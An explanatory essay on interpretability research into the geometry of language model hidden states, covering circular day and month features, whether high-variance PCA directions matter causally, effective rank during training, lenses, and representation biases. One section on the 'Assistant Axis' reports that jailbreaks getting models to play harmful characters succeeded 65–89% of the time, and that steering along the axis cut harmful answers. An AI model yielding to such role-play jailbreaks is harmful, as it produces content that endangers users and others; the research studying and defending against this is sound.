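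Engels and colleagues scored every group by whether it could be broken into simpler parts, which made the search less dependent on visual inspection. A two-dimensional feature is reducible if some rotation turns it into two statistically independent features, or into two features that never occur together. Points on a circle meet neither condition, because knowing one coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the other, and no straight line through the middle contains most of the points. In GPT-2, the groups for days, months and years were among the hardest to reduce. The comparison groups came from the same SAE and went through the same PCA, so the procedure alone can't explain the difference, but this comparison can't show that the model uses the circles.

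To test whether a model uses the circle, researchers have to intervene. The appropriate test is to move a hidden state from Monday's place on the circle to Thursday's, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether the answer to "two days from Monday" becomes Saturday. An equally large move in another direction should not have this effect. Engels and colleagues report intervention experiments supporting the view that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the circles to add days and months. They do not claim this for GPT-2, though its circles look much the same.

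There is similar evidence for a curve with two ends. In 2025 Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text of a fixed width. The model's hidden states represent the number of characters since the last line break as a position along a rippled curve, in a subspace of about six dimensions. Changing the hidden state within this subspace changed where the model predicted a line break. They also found attention heads that rotate this curve to line it up with another curve for the line width, which lets the model detect when the line is nearly full. A horseshoe effect could produce the ripples, but it could not produce the change in predictions or the attention heads that rotate the curve.

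The character count is also hard to explain by word co-occurrence, since the model has to calculate it from the lengths of the tokens. Prieto and colleagues trained small networks on data in which no pair of inputs appeared more often than any other, so correlations between inputs couldn't produce the geometry. One network learned to add numbers modulo 113, where the sum starts again from 0 after 112, and another learned whether one US city lies north, south, east or west of another. The first still put its numbers on circles, and the second learned a map. Keeping only the directions for these circles or for the map's coordinates left the accuracy of both networks above 93%. Removing them reduced it to 3% for addition and 22% for the map.

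### One feature or many

Engels and colleagues treat the circle of months as a single two-dimensional feature. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* suggests that it could instead be twelve one-dimensional features, one for each word, that lie on a circle because of how the words occur together. For the networks that add numbers, the paper instead describes two quantities, a cosine and a sine, that the network needs for its calculation. This description fits less well with the idea that a longer vector means a stronger feature, because doubling a cosine gives a different or impossible value, not a stronger version of the same one.

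Whether features count as reducible depends on the number of dimensions, so the definition alone doesn't answer the question. If each of the twelve months has its own orthogonal direction, the months are reducible, because no two are active at once. Squeezing the same months into a plane makes them irreducible.

Counting SAE entries doesn't help either. Two entries could span the plane, but both would have to be active for most months, which the sparsity penalty discourages. So an SAE tends to spread many entries around the circle, each covering a small part. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a series of SAE entries covers the curve of character counts the same way, and Gurnee and colleagues regard the entries and the curve as two descriptions of one representation.

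The way months combine would distinguish the descriptions. On a perfect circle, January and July are opposite each other, so their vectors add up to zero, and a text that mentions both would look like a text that mentions neither. To represent both, a model also needs the faster waves. With two waves a year, January and July fall on the same point and reinforce each other. At the token "January" only one month applies, so a single feature with twelve possible values describes it well. In a summary of a whole passage, several months may apply at once, which requires features that can add. The usual plot has one vector for each month and looks the same in both cases, so telling them apart would require hidden states from texts that mention two months.

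## Whether high-variance directions are the ones the model uses

The directions with the most variance in a model's hidden states are not always the ones that affect its output, although people who run PCA often assume that they are and that low-variance directions can be dropped. Suppose hidden states have the form $(10a, b)$, where $a$ and $b$ are independently +1 or −1, and the next layer answers "yes" whenever the second coordinate is positive. PC1 is the first axis and holds 100/101 of the variance, or 99%. Deleting PC1 changes none of the answers, but keeping only PC1 reduces the next layer's accuracy to chance.

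The effect of a direction depends on how strongly later layers read it as well as on its variance. If a later layer takes the inner product of the hidden state with a vector $w$, replacing the component along $v_j$ with its average changes the result by an average squared amount of

$$\lambda_j\,(w\cdot v_j)^2.$$

A spectrum gives only the variances $\lambda_j$, not the squared inner products. In the example, PC1 has a variance of 100 and a squared inner product of 0, while PC2 has 1 for both.

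Weight decay gives some reason to expect the model to use high-variance directions more. Reading a feature with a small magnitude takes large weights, which weight decay penalises, so training should tend to give important features larger magnitudes. But variance also depends on other things, such as how often a feature occurs.

Deleting a direction with a large component also makes all the other components larger in a transformer, because each block rescales its input to a fixed length. An ablation (an experiment that deletes part of a model's state) can therefore hurt the model's performance even if no later weight uses the deleted direction.

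### Removing the top directions or keeping only them

Li and colleagues ran this kind of ablation on SciQ, a set of science questions with four answer choices each. In some runs they removed the top 10 or 50 principal components, and in others they kept only those.

| Model | Only top 10 kept | Only top 50 kept | Top 50 removed | Top 10 removed | Original accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.155 | 0.308 | 0.970 | 0.966 | 0.970 |
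| OLMo-2-1B | 0.199 | 0.326 | 0.954 | 0.943 | 0.953 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.202 | 0.327 | 0.906 | 0.893 | 0.896 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.219 | 0.317 | 0.873 | 0.880 | 0.884 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.232 | 0.324 | 0.859 | 0.855 | 0.866 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.225 | 0.318 | 0.835 | 0.849 | 0.838 |

Removing the highest-variance directions changes accuracy by at most about one percentage point, while keeping only those directions destroys it. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.25. If the eigenvalues of a 4,096-dimensional model fell as $1/i$, the top 10 components would hold a third of the variance and the top 50 would hold half, so the removed directions may well account for a large share of the variance.

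The scores with only the top 10 directions are all below chance. On SciQ's standard test set of 1,000 questions, the truncated OLMo model's score of 0.155 would be about seven standard errors below the chance level of 0.25, so the model seems to be systematically biased towards wrong answers. This may be because the top directions favour common words, while the right answer is often a technical term.

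The results refute the simple assumption for this task, because the top directions are neither necessary nor sufficient. They don't show that the top directions matter less than others. Ten random directions would probably produce the same pattern, since removing them leaves more than 99% of the dimensions and keeping them leaves almost nothing. Nor do the results show that the model needs the full spectrum, as Li and colleagues conclude. They kept at most 50 directions, and the model might need 500 or 4,000. (Wang and colleagues' measurements of the residual stream in Llama-3.1-8B, where recovering 99% of the loss took 97% of the dimensions, suggest a number near the top of that range.)

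The ablation result also seems to conflict with Delisle and Tan's finding that Qwen-2.5-7B's loss more than triples when its middle-layer PC1 component is fixed at its average. A difference in layer may explain this. Li and colleagues don't describe the ablation procedure or name the layer, but their other main measurements use the last layer, where the direction of the massive activations has mostly disappeared in at least one Pythia model. The tests also differ, since a multiple-choice score changes only when a wrong answer overtakes the right one, while the loss responds to every change in probability.

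*Each Llama3-8b text uses a different "random" subspace of the activation space* (tailcalled, 2024) describes an informal experiment to measure how many directions the model needs for a single text. tailcalled computed the SVD of the residual-stream vectors from every layer and token of a short passage about the meaning of life, then projected each layer's update onto the top $n$ directions. The smallest $n$ that made the passage as probable as in the unmodified model was 1,886, out of 4,096 dimensions.

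The count of 1,886 dimensions depends heavily on the length of the passage. Roughly 70 tokens across 32 layers give about 2,300 vectors, which can span at most that many dimensions, so matching the passage's probability required about four-fifths of the directions the method could find. A longer passage might well have given a higher count. Text generated within the 1,886 dimensions stayed on topic but was ungrammatical, so matching the probability of one passage doesn't mean the model still works normally.

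For four texts, the subspaces overlapped about as much as random subspaces of the same size. tailcalled calls the work "kind of a null result" and notes that pooling all layers may have hidden layer-specific structure. Ordering directions by singular value instead of by their effect on the predictions was also arbitrary.

### What the phases of training can show

Li and colleagues mainly study how the effective rank falls, grows and falls again during pretraining. They call these phases "warmup", "entropy-seeking" and "compression-seeking". During warmup, the model produces repetitive text that ignores the context. In the last phase, variance concentrates along the top directions.

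The researchers compared these phases with a measure of memorisation, the rank correlation between the model's probabilities and those of a simple model that looks up the longest matching phrase in the training data. In Pythia models, this correlation rose during the expansion, peaked near the end of the expansion, then levelled off or fell slightly. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, rose mostly during the later contraction, while SciQ accuracy rose throughout both phases. Across all checkpoints, SciQ accuracy had a correlation of −0.62 to −0.89 with effective rank.

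After pretraining, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was trained with the Tülu 3.1 recipe. The effective rank rose during supervised fine-tuning on example answers and during preference training on pairs of better and worse answers. It then fell during reinforcement learning that rewarded verifiably correct answers.

Li and colleagues link these trends to changes in behaviour. They fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B on a dataset of conversations and found that checkpoints with more pretraining did better on held-out conversations from that dataset, but no better or slightly worse on a different dataset. After reinforcement learning, the Llama model solved more maths competition problems when it had 16 attempts at each, but fewer when it had 256. Reinforcement learning seems to have made the model better at its usual solutions but less able to find unusual ones.

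Li and colleagues acknowledge that their findings are primarily correlational. Checkpoints from one training run are weak evidence even for a correlation, because anything that changes steadily late in training will track accuracy. The sign of the correlation also depends on the choice of checkpoints. SciQ accuracy and effective rank rose together during the expansion, although their overall correlation is negative.

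The ablation makes it even harder to believe that growth in the top directions caused the improvement in SciQ accuracy. If useful information had moved into those directions, deleting the top 10 or 50 should have undone some of the improvement, but it barely changed the score. The relevant directions could be further down the spectrum, but then growth in the top ones wouldn't explain the improvement.

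A small linear model in the same study provides better causal evidence, but only about what produces the three phases. It learns to classify inputs using the same loss as language models. The phases appear when some classes are more common than others and there are fewer dimensions than classes. Making the classes equally common, adding dimensions, or changing the loss to squared error removes the contraction. Uneven token frequencies and a narrow hidden state could therefore cause the phases in language models too. But the linear model has no abilities comparable to answering questions about facts, so it can't show that the contraction improves such abilities.

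One could repeat the post-training reinforcement learning with a penalty that keeps the effective rank from falling. If the model then kept its success rate at 256 attempts, the drop in effective rank would look more like a cause of the drop in success rate. If the success rate still fell, the lower effective rank would more likely be a by-product of training on a narrower range of answers.

### Do concepts lie in quiet directions?

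Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (May 2026) claimed in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts* that models place concepts in directions with little variance. They studied 27 concepts defined by word pairs, such as male–female and verb–past tense, in 17 models. For each concept, they averaged the differences between the final-layer hidden states of the paired words. They then measured how much of this average's squared length lay along each eigenvector of the unembedding matrix, from strongest to weakest.

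Their main score is the share of the matrix's total squared length that one has passed by the time half of the concept's squared length is included. A score near 1 means that the concept lies far down the spectrum. The average was 0.93 for concepts and 0.76 for random directions. (Random directions score above 0.5 because they spread evenly over all the eigenvectors, while most of the squared length belongs to the first ones.)

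In Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B and OLMoE, though, concepts scored about the same as random directions or lower. Acharya and colleagues report that concepts avoid the top directions in all 17 models, but they base that claim on a second score, which is also negative for random directions.

The second score also matters for their check on the method. Subtracting the hidden states of two similar words cancels whatever the words share, and this alone could make the difference appear to lie in low-variance directions, so they repeated the analysis with SAE entries and linear probes. The probes in Qwen2.5-3B scored −0.185, close to the −0.175 they report for random directions in that model.

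A larger problem for our question is that Acharya and colleagues used the spectrum of the unembedding matrix, which doesn't measure how much hidden states vary along a direction. A direction is quiet here if the output vectors of tokens have little length along it, and the top principal component of the hidden states could lie entirely in such a direction. They acknowledge that the covariance of the activations might show a different structure.

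Acharya and colleagues also tested what these directions do, by adding parts of the concept vectors to hidden states at four layers and measuring perplexity on Wikipedia passages. In Gemma-2-2b, the part in the top tenth of the eigenvectors raised perplexity by 4.8%, compared with 1.8% for the part in the bottom tenth. The top part also raised perplexity more in two Llama models, but in Qwen2.5-3B and Mistral-7B the bottom part raised it as much or more. They chose which steering strengths to highlight after seeing the results for all of them.

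They suggest that models put concepts in quiet directions to avoid disrupting grammar. A simpler explanation covers part of the result. If we add a vector of length $s$ along eigenvector $u_i$ to the final hidden state that the unembedding matrix receives, the average squared change in the logits is

$$s^2\lambda_i.$$

By definition, a push along a quiet direction has less effect on the predictions, whatever the direction represents. This argument is weaker at earlier layers, because later blocks can turn the push into changes along other directions.

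The evidence that grammar occupies the strong directions is also weak. Classifiers identified a word's part of speech better from the top tenth of the eigenvectors than from the bottom tenth in six of eight models, but the gap was at most 5 percentage points. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy was 64.1% from the top tenth and 62.5% from the bottom tenth. Grammatical concepts about verb forms lay as far down the spectrum as concepts about meaning. The study supports the narrower claim that word-level concepts in most of these models lie outside the strongest directions of the output layer.

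### Choosing directions by what they predict

PCA looks only at the hidden states. If we instead choose directions for how well they predict an outcome, far fewer may be enough. An August 2026 study of lenses has an example. A lens estimates a model's final prediction from a hidden state at an earlier point. It multiplies the hidden state by a learned matrix, adds a bias, and passes the result through the model's own final normalisation and unembedding matrix. Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, wrote the learned matrix as

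$$I + BA,$$

where $I$ is the identity and $BA$ has rank at most $r$. They trained lenses on GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions, to minimise the KL divergence from the model's real predictions.

They first trained a lens with no rank limit and took the SVD of its difference from the identity. The top 64 singular directions accounted for 59% of the sum of squares, and truncating the lens to rank 64 raised the KL divergence at the final layer by 54%. A lens trained at rank 64 from the start came within 7% of the full one. That gap is small compared with the range of divergence across full lenses trained from different random starts, which was 0.039 to 0.049. Averaged over all layers, the rank-64 lens was about 10% worse than the full one.

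A rank-64 update works almost as well as the full one, but the SVD doesn't find it. The singular values are still useful, since projecting the full lens onto a random 64-dimensional subspace increased the divergence more than tenfold. Pettyjohn and colleagues explain that the SVD misses the better update because it treats every input direction equally, while the lens only needs to be accurate on hidden states that occur, and only in ways that affect the predictions. Truncating the SVD with a correction for the inputs, as one can do for weight matrices, would probably close some of the gap.

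The identity passes all 768 dimensions of the hidden state to the output layer, and only the correction to it has low rank, so 64 dimensions may not be enough to predict the output.

A similar contrast appears in research that uses language models to predict brain activity. Paris and Finn (2026), in *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity*, used recordings of people who were listening to a podcast, watching a film or listening to stories. They compared two ways of choosing $k$ directions in a model's hidden states. One was PCA. The other, reduced-rank regression, works as follows:

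1. Fit a linear map $W$ from the hidden states $X$ to the brain responses.
2. Compute the predicted responses $XW$ and take their top $k$ right singular vectors $V_k$.
3. Use the columns of $WV_k$ as directions in the space of hidden states.

They then fitted a new linear predictor using only those directions and tested it on responses it hadn't seen. Reduced-rank regression needed tens of dimensions to reach nearly its best performance, with an average of 20 for the podcast, while PCA generally needed hundreds.

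Some gap is unavoidable because PCA doesn't use the brain responses. A linear model always needs just one direction to predict a single electrode, if we choose the right one. Beyond this, Paris and Finn found that the same few directions work for many electrodes, and that directions identified in some people also worked well in others. Noise in the recordings could hide weaker responses and make the number of directions look smaller than it is.

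These directions help a researcher predict brain activity, but the language model itself might make little use of them. The study shows only that variance is a poor way to choose directions for that prediction. Paris and Finn report the low-rank result across all their models, including a GPT-2 with random weights, so the small number of directions may not come from training on language.

### A principal component that changes behaviour

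Some principal components affect what a model does. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for directions that distinguish the characters a chat model can play. They told three models to act as each of 275 roles, such as a consultant, a bard or a ghost, and asked the same 240 questions in every role. For each role, they averaged the hidden states over the answers in which the model actually played it. They then centred these averages and ran PCA. PC1 had roles such as evaluator and consultant at one end and roles such as bohemian, trickster and ghost at the other.

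The model's ordinary answers, which were not part of the PCA, lay close to the consultant end of PC1 but in the middle range of the other leading components. Lu and colleagues therefore defined the Assistant Axis as the average hidden state for ordinary answers minus the average over roles. The axis's cosine similarity with PC1 was above 0.71 in the middle layer of every model.

They then added vectors along the axis to the hidden states while the models were answering. Steering away from the Assistant made models more likely to claim a human or invented identity. Steering towards it reduced harmful answers to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around safety training) that told the model to play a harmful character. Without steering, those prompts succeeded 65–89% of the time.

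They also tried a gentler intervention that changes a hidden state only if its projection onto the axis is too low. With $v$ as the unit vector along the axis and $\tau$ as the threshold, it replaces $h$ with

$$h - v\,\min(h\cdot v - \tau,\ 0).$$

The intervention raises the projection $h\cdot v$ to $\tau$ if it is below $\tau$, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Applying it at several layers of Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence.

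Most of these experiments used the Assistant Axis, but Lu and colleagues repeated them with PC1. Steering had similar effects, while the threshold method reduced harmful answers less than it had with the Assistant Axis.

This is good evidence that the direction matters. The interpretation of PC1 was tested on ordinary answers, which had not shaped it. Steering in opposite directions had opposite effects on harmful answers, which general damage to the model would not explain, and the benchmark scores also count against general damage. The same kind of PC1 appeared in three models from different companies. Steering equally far along PC2 or a random direction would be a useful comparison.

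PC1's high variance was informative in this experiment because the dataset was built to vary only the role. Every role answered the same questions, so averaging removed most of the variation between topics and tokens and left mostly the differences between roles. In ordinary conversations, all the role components together account for only 19–34% of the variance, so PCA of those hidden states might have produced a quite different PC1.

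Even with the designed dataset, PC1 didn't clearly separate Assistant-like roles from the others in Llama 3.1 70B, and steering the base model along it gave ambiguous results. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend using the difference of averages instead of PC1. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) finds that thresholds set on English text don't transfer to other languages.

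### Simple and early features take up more variance

Variance is also likely to be misleading in general, because it depends on more than how much a network uses a feature. Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks on data whose features they controlled. Features that were easy to compute from the input accounted for more of the variance in the representation than complex ones, even when both played much the same part in the network's output. Features that the network learned earlier, or that were more common in the training data, also accounted for more of the variance.

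For example, suppose a network writes an easy feature with variance 9 and a hard one with variance 1, along orthogonal directions, and the next layer reads them with weights 1 and 3 respectively. Removing either feature changes the output by an average squared amount of $\lambda_j(w\cdot v_j)^2 = 9$, but PCA would attribute 90% of the variance to the easy feature.

In *Representation biases* (2025), Lampinen and colleagues examine why this happens. Training the network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it, so the order of learning is only part of the explanation. They also point out that all the natural ways to represent a linear feature are the same up to a linear transformation, while a nonlinear feature may have several that aren't related in this way.

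Li and colleagues' linear model suggests how an early advantage could last. Once the features and the classifier weights line up, the singular value of direction $k$ grows at a rate of

$$|\dot\sigma_k| = \eta\,|g_k|\,\sigma_k,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g_k$ measures the remaining error along that direction. For the same error, a direction that is already twice as large grows twice as fast. A feature learned early could therefore keep a larger share of the variance without being more important.

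*Everyone Was Right* (Houghton, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a related mismatch. The researchers trained small networks on an artificial language in which the next token depended on the current word, its grammatical class, and the particular combination of the two. They varied the strength of these three effects over the same set of values, but the word still took up the largest share of the hidden layer at every width they tried. A factor's share of a representation therefore needn't match its effect on the output.

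The bias may be partly useful, because a common feature takes up more variance and also affects more predictions. Variance could therefore still be a rough guide to a feature's effect on the average loss. It would be a worse guide to features that are rare but decisive, such as whether a request is dangerous. The controlled experiments also used much simpler data than real text. *Representation biases* cites other work that found similar biases in larger models with more natural data, but the size of the bias in language models is still uncertain. Nor does the bias show that low-variance directions are usually important, since many of them may do very little.

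### Structure in the data and structure in the model

Bilal Chughtai and Lucius Bushnaq raised a broader objection in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a 2025 essay from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. They argue that methods which decompose activations one layer at a time are likely to find "features of the activations", which explain the activations' statistics, rather than "features of the model", which the model uses in its computations. The objection applies to SAEs as well as to PCA.

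Linear layers make the worry concrete. If the inputs to a layer have covariance $C$ and the layer multiplies them by $W$, the outputs have covariance

$$W^\top C\,W.$$

If $W$ is a random rotation, the covariance of the outputs has exactly the same eigenvalues as the covariance of the inputs. A clear PC1 in the outputs would then reflect a pattern in the data rather than anything the layer learned. Heap and colleagues give a less artificial example, in which they found interpretable SAE entries in transformers with random weights.

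A network can also add structure that the data lack. In Houghton and colleagues' artificial languages, some versions had no effect specific to particular combinations of word and class. ReLU networks still detectably represented such an effect in 45% of runs, against about 5% expected by chance. It was tiny, with a median of 0.6% of the representation in the widest networks. Linear networks can't produce it, so it comes from the ReLU, not the language.

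In the comments on *activation space interpretability may be doomed*, one reader argued that it should be possible to tell from the activations alone that a space splits into independent parts. The response was that the activations could split this way without the model using the split. In another exchange, the participants agreed that the essay contains no conclusive argument, which is why its title says "may be".

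The objection seems right that activations alone can't prove which directions a model uses, but it seems too pessimistic about using them to find candidates. Training rewards a model for preserving patterns in the data that help it predict text, so patterns in its activations are a reasonable place to look. Lu and colleagues found their axis this way and then tested it by steering.

But steering doesn't fully answer the objection. Steering along PC1 and steering along the Assistant Axis had similar effects, even though a cosine of 0.71 means that only half of PC1's squared length lies along the axis. The experiments show that both directions influence how the model presents itself. They don't show whether the model's own computation uses either direction as a single feature, or whether both are mixtures of several features that the model reads separately. Finding out would require tracing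 which heads and neurons read from this part of the hidden state, and along which directions.
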